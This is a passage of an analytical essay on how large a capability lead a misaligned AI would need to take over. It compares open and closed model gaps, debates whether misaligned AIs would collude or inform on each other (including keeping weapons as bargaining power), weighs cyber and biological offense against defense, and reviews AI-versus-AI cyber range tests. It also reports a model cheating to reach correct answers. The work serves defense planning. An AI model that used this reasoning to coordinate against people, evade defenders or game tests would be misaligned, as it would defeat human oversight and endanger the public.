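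*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model's score on a general index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. Epoch AI made a similar comparison for every day from January to late May 2026 and averaged the results, counting an open model as level if the closed one was not significantly better. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry with Jaeho Lee at Epoch AI, gives a later estimate for cybersecurity alone. Two government bodies tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, after its release in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the British results, and the American results come from CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

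| Source | What the source compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability of Amazon Ergo, the best American one, on the same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
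| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | About 4 months |

Most of the figures are between three and seven months, but they depend on the method and the date of measurement. Epoch AI's figure rises from four months to six if the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than the closed model's. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day until 3 December.

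The measured gap also depends on the type of test. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this second comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or failed to keep track of a long plan. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. The larger figures are probably more accurate for a takeover attempt, since nobody has practised for one.

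The sources disagree on whether the gap is closing. AISI's latest figure is lower than the 6–10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's average rose from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four in early 2026.

### Why these gaps are only a proxy

The figures would equal the lead only if the best closed model were misaligned and the best open-weight model were the best trusted system, and neither is a safe assumption.

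An open-weight model can be untrustworthy even though anyone can inspect it. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model also violated instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular. If defenders ruled out GLM-5.3, they would have to use an older or weaker model, and the lead would be longer than the table suggests.

The best trusted system might instead be another company's closed model. On Epoch AI's general index for October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In early 2026, eight points on this index corresponded to about four months, so three points might be six or seven weeks. On cybersecurity, Opus 5.5 and Astra both scored 171, and GLM-5.3 scored 160. If one of the leading models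 were misaligned and another trustworthy, the misaligned model's lead could be close to zero.

By late 2026, several American companies were roughly within three months of the frontier on public tests, as Kokotajlo had wanted. But he wanted them to stay that close during an intelligence explosion, which is harder because a company whose AI does most of its research can use its lead to get further ahead. Raschka and Epoch AI also warn that the laboratories may have had better models in private, and a misaligned AI could act before its developer released it.

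Comparing capability alone also leaves out cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. A defender with the cheaper model could run it about two and a half times as often for the same money. The extra runs would help with work that divides easily, such as searching millions of lines of code for known types of flaw, but would help less if the attacker's advantage lay in plans that no number of copies of the weaker model would produce.

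### Whether the runners-up would side with people

A misaligned AI's lead can change abruptly if other misaligned AIs choose sides. Suppose the strongest misaligned AI has a capability of 100, another has 95, and the best trusted system has 60. If the second AI helps the defenders, the strongest is effectively 5 points ahead of them. If the two misaligned AIs work together, they are at least 40 points ahead.

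Finnveden expects misaligned superintelligences to join forces and divide the gains, while Davidson hopes that one of them would inform on the rest. Whether one would inform depends on whether people could make it a better offer. In an example from GideonF, another participant, three AIs that took over together might each get a third of all future resources, but one that helped people defeat the other two might ask for 80%.

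The AI's better choice depends on how likely each arrangement is to deliver what it promises. If the conspiracy were certain to succeed and its members certain to share fairly, the AI should prefer the human offer only if that offer had at least a 42% chance of being honoured. If the conspiracy had a 50% chance of delivering, the human offer would need a 21% chance. Anything that makes a joint takeover harder therefore also makes betraying it more attractive, so ordinary defences and deals reinforce each other.

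Davidson thinks courts and contracts give people an advantage at making deals. He adds that AIs would be at best as good at communicating with one another as with humans, and that revolutionaries often turn on each other. Finnveden answers that the AIs wouldn't have to trust promises, because they could arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, for instance by controlling some of the weapons. Davidson replies that people could make similar arrangements, though he concedes that AIs might be more willing to go through with it.

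People would find some of those arrangements hard to accept. Finnveden notes that a few individuals can't easily give an AI legal rights that later governments won't reverse, let alone weapons to punish a broken promise. A large bitcoin wallet might satisfy an AI that wants only a modest amount, but not one that always wants more. Finnveden adds that if people are relying on giving away most of the future's resources, they should say so plainly, because it would be a great loss even if it worked.

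An informer also has to be believed. Finnveden thinks that beyond some level of capability, people probably could not judge which AIs were misaligned or which technical proposals would leave humans in charge. He doubts that debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, would help, because the judge could not access some of the relevant information and some arguments would be too tangled to check. Davidson is more hopeful about simple evidence, such as experiments showing that an AI knew the right answer and withheld it. Thane Ruthenis rejects even tools with mathematical guarantees, since a superintelligence could design them to exploit bugs in the software that checks the proofs.

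Davidson accepts that a careful AI might choose only plans too complicated for an informer to explain, but he notes that this would rule out some of its options. The possibility of betrayal therefore raises the threshold a little, even if no AI ever informs. I find no reason in the exchange to expect this effect to persist when the AI's lead is very large, though it could matter a good deal for AIs only somewhat better than people.

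### What would settle the question

Four kinds of evidence would narrow the disagreement, and only some of them are within reach:

- **The ratio at which defence fails.** Testers could give a weaker trusted AI and a stronger attacker equal budgets, widen the gap step by step, and record where the defence collapses. If it held against an attacker eight times as capable, a six-month lead would be tolerable even with capability doubling every two months.
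- **The quickest route.** If every plausible takeover needed years of construction, Davidson would be right that six months hardly matters. One credible route that took weeks would be enough to support Kokotajlo.
- **The private gap.** Companies could tell governments when their unreleased models first reached each score, which would replace guesses about hidden leads with dates.
- **Loyalty between AIs.** Researchers could give models from different developers the chance to report a plot, with and without a reward. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so frequent betrayal would be weaker evidence than frequent collusion.

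A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested starting from an upper bound on the necessary lead. An AI that controlled more than half of the world's economic output could probably win by military force alone, without any unproven persuasion technology. The true requirement must be lower, and estimates could work down from this bound by asking how much each easier route would reduce it.

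## Whether attack or defence gains more from the same AI

A misaligned AI might not need to be more capable than the defenders' AI to take over. If the same AI helps attackers more than defenders, people could match every advance and still become easier to beat. But trusted AI could fall somewhat behind without disaster if defenders gain more.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides invest more in a conflict. In its models of ground invasions and the search for software flaws, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Better AI has a similar effect to more investment, because each side gets more out of the same money.

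For example, a defender with too few troops to cover a border leaves gaps where an attacker can mass its forces. If both armies keep growing, the defender eventually fills the gaps, while the attacker can usefully fit only so many troops into one place. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940. France had not extended them along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the defence would plausibly have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

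### A program with ten flaws

In the software model, a program contains *N* flaws that nobody knows about yet. The attacker finds *a* of them and the defenders find *d*, and the defenders repair every flaw they find. Each side's discoveries are random and independent of the other's, and nobody adds new flaws. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect to have this many usable flaws:

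*a* × (*N* − *d*)/*N*

The fraction is the share of flaws the defenders missed. The table assumes a program with ten flaws and two sides equally good at finding them. The averages come from Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, and the attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw follows from the same assumptions.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, on average | Chance the attacker has at least one |
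|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | Over 99% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

As both sides find more flaws, the attacker gains on average until each side has found half of them, and loses after that. But an attacker that needs only one flaw loses almost nothing until the defenders find the last one. The model is therefore reassuring about attacks that need many flaws or must get past several separate defences, but much less reassuring about attacks that need only one flaw.

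In the model, the number of flaws an attacker must find rises slowly at first as defenders find more, then very fast. To have one usable flaw on average, the attacker has to find about 1.1 flaws if the defenders find one, 2 if they find five, and all 10 if they find nine. If the defenders find more than nine, even the most skilled attacker can't reach that average. If the takeover threshold rose in a similar way as defence improved, both pessimists who think early defensive AI adds little and optimists who think very thorough defence adds a great deal could be right.

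### What the model leaves out

Two sides with the same AI would probably find many of the same flaws. In the extreme case, both find the same five, the defenders repair them, and the attacker has none left instead of an average of 2.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that this overlap favours defenders, and think automated tools may produce more of it than human researchers do. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) asks whether stronger AI systems find everything that weaker ones find. If they do, defenders with the best system have little to fear from attackers with a worse one.

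The total number of flaws matters even more. Withers thinks the supply of flaws in complex software is effectively inexhaustible as long as people write software as they do now. Suppose a large system has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100. The attacker can use 99 of them on average. If better AI lets each side find 1,000, the attacker can use 900. Further improvement starts to help defenders only once each side finds more than 5,000, which could be a long way off.

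Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run only if they find most of the flaws in their software faster than developers introduce new ones. AI will almost certainly increase the amount of code in the world, and new code delays this outcome by adding flaws. Defenders can also reduce the number of flaws, for example by simplifying critical programs or proving parts of them secure.

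In some conflicts, equal growth on both sides may never start to favour the defender. In a simple model of missile defence, each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target, and the defender fires one at each incoming missile. On average, two missiles get through if 10 come, and 20 get through if 100 come. To reverse this, the defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are less sure that the same is true of drones, which can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers in turn. If drones behave like missiles, an industrial boom shared equally by both sides would still favour the attacker in Kokotajlo's scenario, where France faces a robot army.

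### Why attackers may gain more

In September 2026, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI agents, which act on their own instead of just giving advice, as freely as attackers can. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Chismon gives two reasons. First, automated tools do well when there is a clear signal of success, which attackers have because an attack either works or doesn't, but defenders often lack. Second, a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, while a mistaken defensive action can break the live system it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

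Unreliability can hurt defenders much more than attackers. In an invented example, an attacking agent that fails nine times out of ten still succeeds against five of 50 targets on average. A defensive agent that is right 99% of the time makes ten mistakes in every thousand actions, and one of them might shut down a hospital's records. Withers makes the same point about unreliable AI, citing a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that caused widespread disruption in July 2024. An attacker might also trick an automated defence into locking out the people it serves.

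Clear signals also help in training AI to attack. Developers can improve an AI by rewarding it for success, which works best when a computer can check the result. Withers notes that a computer can often check whether an AI has found and exploited a flaw, though it is harder to tell whether one step in a long intrusion has brought the attacker closer to its goal.

Chismon's argument is strongest for actions on running systems. It is weaker for a company searching its own unreleased code, which gets nearly as clear a signal as an attacker because it can test whether a suspected flaw is real, and a bad repair breaks only a test copy. Chismon says that making autonomous defence safe enough to rely on is still an unsolved problem, but he doesn't regard it as permanent. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising reports for human analysts. The NCSC has a framework for judging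 how risky it is to automate an action, based on factors such as how far its effects reach and how easily people can reverse it.

Being able to fail and try again may also help criminals more than an AI that wants to take over. A criminal who fails against one company can try another, but a misaligned AI that fails and leaves traces could alert its developers, who might then shut it down or retrain it. The AIs Karnofsky describes avoid isolated attacks for roughly this reason. A misaligned AI would therefore need reliability almost as much as the defenders do, at least until it had copies running where nobody could reach them.

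### Equal access at unequal cost

Withers also argues that the cost of running AI could favour attackers. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run once written, so a defender can use it everywhere. The most capable AI is expensive to run, and it often does better the longer it runs. Defenders have to examine everything, but an attacker can spend its whole budget on a few promising places.

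Suppose a thorough search with the best model costs $1,000 per software component, and a company has 5,000 components. The defender needs $5 million to search them all, while an attacker who picks 20 needs $20,000. Withers reports that the price of any given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year, so a year later the defender could do the same search for $500,000 or less. By then, however, the attacker can afford to use a better, more expensive model on its 20 components. Both sides can buy the same AI, but the defender can afford to use only last year's model across the whole company, which in effect gives the attacker a one-year lead on the components it chooses to search.

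Shared software components reduce the problem, because one search for flaws can protect the thousands of companies that use them, if those companies install the repair. The cost argument is therefore stronger for software that a single organisation wrote for itself, which may include the control systems of a power station or a ministry.

Withers also worries about AI that carries out a whole attack without human help. Sophisticated operations used to take months of preparation and thousands of hours of work, which helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI removes that delay, attackers can strike when it suits them militarily. Withers called such AI speculative in September 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra models have since completed whole attacks on simulated networks, which makes this part of the argument much less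 hypothetical.

Withers writes that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, and he doesn't conclude that attackers must win. He says he gives more space to attackers' possible gains because a shift in their favour would be so serious, not because the evidence for it is stronger.

### What defenders can do that attackers cannot

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected nine common arguments that cyberspace favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), he considers how AI would change each one. He doesn't combine them into an overall verdict, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals. The table gives six of the defenders' advantages.

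| Defenders' advantage | How AI could strengthen it | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| They design their own networks | Small organisations could set up their systems as well as the best-defended companies | Attackers could trick a defensive AI into making harmful changes |
| They can limit how much damage an attack does | AI could identify dangers that people overlook | Automation could remove manual controls and the skill to use them |
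| They can watch their own networks | AI could examine data that people now discard | Attackers could disguise their activity in ways that deceive the AI |
| They can install powerful computers on site | They could run larger models than an intruder can use without being noticed | Attackers can study public code on their own computers |
| An intruder may have to pass several layers | AI could expel intruders sooner | AI could make many more attempts |
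| They outnumber attackers and share what they learn | A discovery by one AI could protect everyone | Some hardware flaws are hard to repair even after everyone knows about them |

Several of the defender's advantages come from owning the network. The owner can read all of its code, examine every connection and slow down anything suspicious. An intruder has to avoid attention, so it may be limited to running a small model or sending very little data to a bigger one elsewhere. The defender could then make fuller use of the same AI inside the network. The defender has this advantage only once the attacker is inside, because nobody limits what the attacker does on its own computers beforehand.

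Owners can also search their software for flaws before attackers can, which is the main reason for Buterin's optimism about software. In the ten-flaw example, a developer who found and repaired all ten before release would leave none for even a much stronger attacker to exploit. This advantage is weaker for the old software that many organisations already run, because attackers can start searching it on the same day as defenders.

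Lohn's policy brief, *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), says defenders could gain more from AI than attackers, provided that AI does routine defensive work reliably and defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. Defenders could then impose delays, such as lockouts after several wrong passwords or a human confirmation before anyone deletes critical files. Lohn recommends that developers and funders reward reliability more than originality, because defenders have many simple tasks they must get right, whereas attackers rely more on novelty and care less about errors. He still expects attackers to gain some strategic advantages, including more attempts and better timing.

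If an intruder has to pass four layers of defence and has an independent 50% chance at each, it gets through about 6% of the time. An attacker that makes a hundred independent attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once. If defenders cut the chance at each layer to 10%, the success rate would fall to one in 10,000, and the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be only about 1%. Repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to notice and trace the attacker.

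In a May 2025 brief, Lohn described layered defences as promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers, but by December he was more worried. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an article in which he warned that such defences could break down against attackers that adapt and work on a large scale. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so its attempts are not independent and its chances of success improve. The defenders' AI can also learn from these attempts, but only if it detects them.

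### How much speed matters

Cyberattacks have run automatically for decades, as Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, points out in a September 2026 post, MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that spread by copying itself, infected a tenth of the internet in under a day. In 2003 SQL Slammer reached almost every vulnerable computer within ten minutes. Language models are slow compared with programs like these. Hutchins rejects security companies' frequent claims that attackers now move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them.

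Many attacks slow down after the first break-in, when human operators try to reach more of the network. CrowdStrike found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes after breaking in to reach another computer or a more powerful account. That time had been falling steadily since 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so Hutchins sees little evidence that AI caused the decline.

He objects that AI defence often speeds up the wrong step. Suppose an organisation takes ten minutes to recognise an attack and two hours to agree on a response and carry it out. An AI that recognised the attack instantly would shorten the total by less than 8%, and the average intruder would still have time to move beyond the first computer. Letting somebody act sooner, or setting up the network so that one compromised computer doesn't give access to others, would help more. This fits with Chismon's argument, though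 Chismon gives good reasons for keeping a person involved.

Some of Hutchins's evidence is now out of date. He points out that Mythos Preview fully compromised an undefended test network in only three of ten attempts, but by December the Astra models had beaten a harder one in every completed run. He also wrote that most attackers weren't adopting generative AI, but in November the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September, across several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved was new, which supports Hutchins's view that basic security still stops many attacks.

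His reasons for doubting that criminals will adopt AI don't apply to a misaligned AI. Criminals can often buy a cheaper service that works well enough, whereas an AI attacker has its own abilities from the start. His case for prevention applies much better, since fixing a known weakness stops both people and AIs from exploiting it. But fixing known weaknesses would not be enough against an AI that kept finding new ones.

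Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* expects attackers to gain in the short term and defenders in the long term, much as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. It also describes an AI's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion almost at once with the help of its own AI agents. This fast detection limited the attack, but the AI had already got in.

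### Why biology is different

Bengio and colleagues cite work finding that attackers currently have the advantage in biology. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to later research, but their model suggests how biology differs from cybersecurity. A software company that finds a flaw can write one patch and send it to millions of computers at almost no cost. After a laboratory identifies a new pathogen, somebody still has to develop a treatment or vaccine, test it, manufacture it and deliver it, and people have to accept it.

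The same AI could therefore save the two sides different amounts of time. Suppose that designing a vaccine takes two months, and testing, manufacturing and delivering it takes ten. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the total would fall only from 12 months to a little over ten. An attacker held back mainly by a lack of knowledge could gain much more. But attackers also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and an AI needs people or robots to do the physical work. If those needs were the main obstacle, the attacker's advantage would shrink.

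Defenders can avoid some of their delay by preparing protections that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, such as Buterin's air filters and germicidal lamps. These don't have to be perfect, because an outbreak can die down even if some infections get through, whereas a single flaw in software may be all an attacker needs. Defence against disease could thus reach its turning point with incomplete coverage, although too late for the people infected first. Attackers may currently have the advantage mostly because few buildings have such equipment, and people could install more of it without any advance in AI.

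### Why the average misleads

The balance between attack and defence depends on the attacker's goal and, as Garfinkel and Dafoe point out, on the form of conflict and who the opponents are. Averaging this balance across fields is misleading because an attacker can often choose where to fight.

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success through computer networks, 10% through persuasion and 30% through biology. The average is 15%, but an attacker that knows these chances will choose biology and have a 30% chance. If it can try all three independently, and needs only one success, its chance rises to about 40%. Halving its chance through computer networks would lower that total by only about 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 13 points for biology.

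If a takeover instead requires success in every field, the attacker's chance is 0.15%, and halving any one of the three risks would halve the total. Real plans probably lie between these two cases. Causing a pandemic would not by itself give an AI control of the survivors, but a credible threat of one might let it skip some of the other steps.

An attacker also has to know which field is weakest. Human defenders often misjudge their own weaknesses, and an AI could misjudge them too, especially where it can't practise without revealing itself. Defenders can exploit this by keeping some preparations secret, though an AI that helps run them will know about them. If defenders can't tell which field an attacker would choose, they gain more by raising the worst-protected field to a tolerable level than by perfecting the field where AI already helps them most.

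## Tests of AI attackers against AI defenders

Most of the direct evidence about AI attack and defence comes from computer networks, because researchers can repeatedly test AI attacks on a copy of a company's network but can't run such tests on a pandemic or an election.

In a static test, an AI attacks machines that testers have set up, and the testers record how far it gets. No one responds to the attack. In a defended test, a person or another AI guards the network and can change passwords, block connections or disconnect machines during the attack.

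A static test measures an absolute requirement because the network doesn't change in response to the attacker. A more secure network raises the requirement, but it stays absolute as long as the defenders don't improve too. A defended test measures a relative requirement, at least for break-ins, because it shows whether *A* is high enough for one value of *D*. Testers need several defenders of different strengths to learn how steeply the threshold rises with *D*.

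Static tests also become less informative as models improve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest individual hacking tasks every time. Each would take a human expert at least eight hours, and AISI had limited the model's computing budget. Without the limit, success rates were so high that the institute couldn't estimate how long a task the best models could handle.

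### Simulated companies with nobody on guard

AISI tests longer attacks on whole simulated networks. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small company network, and Cooling Tower is a second network that no model had completed before May. In both, the attacker starts with access to the network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the run counts for Zero Energy, a more secure network that AISI introduced in December.

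| Network | Model | Successful runs | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | None |

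After its first test of Mythos Preview, AISI said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported. AISI planned to build networks with security software on the machines and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has security software but no real-time incident response.

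AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

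Besides the lack of active defenders and the disabled safeguards, Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes several other conditions:

- Some Windows protections were off because they didn't work well on the simulated machines.
- The machines had security updates only from before September 2026.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems more directly than AISI had intended.
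- The network was small and used no cloud services. It had no real users and none of the outdated equipment that companies accumulate.
- The models had a single, narrow goal.

Most of these conditions helped the attacker, but some may have hindered it, since outdated equipment often gives intruders an easy way in and real employees sometimes fall for deception. AISI also thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results.

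Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of skill, but they don't show that the model would almost never fail. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row in about one of every 20 such tests. All the runs also used the same network, with the same faulty router.

The absence of defenders may matter more than any other test condition. GPT-6.2 Astra worked for more than 15 hours in the median run, so a security team that noticed it after two hours would have had more than 13 hours left to disconnect it. The test can't show whether a team would have noticed, or whether the model would have behaved more carefully if discovery had had consequences for it.

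The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models was also abrupt. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Success or failure on one fixed network gives little warning of such a change, because a model that fails narrowly and one that fails badly can both score zero.

### The same networks with a defender added

AISI's results can't show how much a defender would have helped. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, April 2026) tested this by having an AI attack the same networks with and without another AI defending them. The attacker in these comparisons was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells alias2-mini, and others work for CYBER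 RANGES, which supplied the two most realistic networks.

The defender had large advantages. On those two networks, it had a full description of each, administrator passwords and the monitoring system, and it started 30 minutes early. The attacker had to discover almost everything for itself.

Without a defender, the attacker captured between 41% and 100% of its targets. With one, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give a range of 0–55%. These are shares of the machines or hidden markers in a network, not chances that an attack would succeed. The full results are less tidy than the two ranges:

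| Network | Where the defender worked | Lost with no defender | Lost with Opus 4.6 defending | Lost with alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | One machine | 6 of 6 markers | 4 | 4 |
| 6 machines | All machines | 6 of 6 markers | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines | One machine | 20 of 30 markers | 18–21 | 18–20 |
| 30 machines | All machines | 20 of 30 markers | 0 | 0 |
| Technology company | Whole network | 11 of 13 machines | 6 | 11 |
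| Healthcare provider and government agency | Whole network | 16 machines | 0 | 0 |

The 55% appears to come from the technology company, where the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11. The range therefore leaves out the defenders that guarded only one machine, against which the attacker still captured 60–70% of the markers. It also leaves out alias2-mini's failure at the same company, when the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. A range that included every defended run would run from complete protection to none.

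The AI defender's effect depended heavily on how much of the network it covered. On the 30-machine network, an AI guarding one machine made almost no difference, because the attacker could use other machines with the same weaknesses. Partial deployment of AI defenses poses the same problem on a larger scale.

Full coverage stopped the attacker completely on the two smaller networks, but on the 30-machine network the defenders blocked so much traffic that nobody could reach any of the servers. This still counted as a perfect defence because the score was based only on markers.

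The technology company's network is more informative because neither defender stopped the attack there. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker needed about 12 hours instead of 4 and took control of 6 machines. The defender changed passwords across the company but failed to secure the monitoring system, which gave the attacker another way in. The delay would be valuable if people used it to disconnect the attacker, but the experiment didn't include anyone who could.

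Alias2-mini detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. Alias2-mini also removed malware left from an earlier intrusion, which Opus 4.6 had missed. But it didn't change the passwords that mattered, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own computer. Its faster detection achieved nothing here, much as Hutchins's argument about speeding up the wrong step would suggest.

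Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this failure to their instructions, which they wrote for Opus 4.6 and didn't adapt for the smaller model. That could be right, but they didn't test adapted instructions, and Alias Robotics has a commercial reason to prefer this explanation to a lack of ability. The failure is more credible because the company had nothing to gain from finding it.

The last row of the table makes the defenders look more effective than they were. Without defenders, the attacker needed about 48 hours, spread over five sessions, to capture the healthcare provider and the government agency. The researchers ended the defended runs after about seven hours with Opus 4.6 and under five with alias2-mini, because the attacker had stopped making progress. In an undefended session of just over four hours, the attacker captured only three machines, so the difference for attacks of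 similar length is much smaller than 16 machines against none.

It is also unclear how much alias2-mini contributed to that result, because it set up its blocking rules on its own computer instead of on the firewalls and watched the wrong part of the network. Strong passwords and other protections in place from the start kept the attacker out, so for a defender of this strength, a well-built network mattered more than an active response.

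One result favours the view that defenders can manage with weaker AI. alias2-mini captured none of the 164 markers when it attacked the eight smaller test networks, but as a defender it matched Opus 4.6 on both networks where the researchers compared them. Closing known weaknesses evidently takes much less ability than exploiting them in sequence, which counts against the claim that a defender needs all of its attacker's skills. But the weaker model was enough only where the work was routine. The stronger defender did better at the technology company, which required more judgement.

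The samples are also very small, with one run per defender on each of the two realistic networks. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so the researchers think their results probably overestimate how well defenders detect intruders.

### When the network matters more than the defender

A June follow-up, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), added 20 runs, all with an AI defender. Opus 4.6 imitated five known state-linked hacking groups and attacked a company network and a military one. The defender was again either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, with a 30-minute head start.

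The attacker succeeded in all ten runs on the company network, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. In eight of those runs, it used the defenders' security software against them. On the military network, all ten runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. This pattern held regardless of which group the attacker imitated or which defender it faced.

AI defence appeared not to work on the company network but to work nearly always on the military network, so a test on only one of them would have been misleading. The experiment had no undefended runs for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the defenders. Each run lasted about six hours, which may have been too short for the attacker to capture the military network even without a defender. The researchers think more time would have made no difference, because by then the attacker was repeating itself.

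### Whether the services stay up

Stopping an attack is of little use if the defender does it by shutting down the hospital it is protecting. An earlier experiment, in October 2025, took this into account. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), by Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, describes 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking competitions. This work also came from Alias Robotics, but both sides used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

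In each match, two teams received identical machines with the same flaws. Each team had one AI defending its own machine and another attacking its opponent's. A match lasted 15 minutes, and the platform deducted points whenever a machine's services stopped working. With two teams per match, there were 46 results for attack and 46 for defence:

| Outcome | Number of teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
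| The defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| It repaired a flaw and services stayed up | 11 | 23.9% |
| It repaired a flaw, services stayed up and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders repaired a flaw significantly more often than attackers got in (*p* = 0.019). That advantage disappeared when services also had to stay up. On the strictest measure, defenders succeeded 15.2% of the time and attackers 28.3%, though a difference that large could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.21).

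The researchers interpret the stricter comparisons as near-parity between attack and defence, but the evidence for parity is weak because there were so few matches. The 95% confidence interval for the strictest comparison runs from a 4-point advantage for defenders to a 30-point advantage for attackers.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that the same machine can be both repaired and broken into. In the match-by-match results, attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines where the defender had repaired a flaw (32%) and 5 of the 21 where it hadn't (24%). This doesn't mean that repairs make machines less safe, since some attackers probably got in before the repair, and an obvious flaw is easier for both sides to find. But the overlap does make the 54.3% repair rate a poor measure of protection.

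The strictest measure has the opposite fault, because it counts a machine as a failure if nobody repaired anything, even when no attacker got in. Without the repair requirement, 18 of 46 machines (39%) count as successes because they stayed up throughout and had no intruder. An owner would probably care most about this figure, but it partly reflects the attackers' limits, since only one of them gained full control of a machine. Every match had a defender, so the experiment can't show how many intrusions the defenders prevented. People also had to redirect the agents at times.

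AI defenders can repair software without interrupting its service. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an attacking AI and a defending AI take turns on a pharmacy management program with ten known flaws. The attacker reported what it had broken into, the defender repaired it, and the attacker tried again. After five rounds, the defence succeeded in 90% of cases, and no repair disrupted the service. When the agents cooperated instead of competing, up to 60% of cases involved a disruption.

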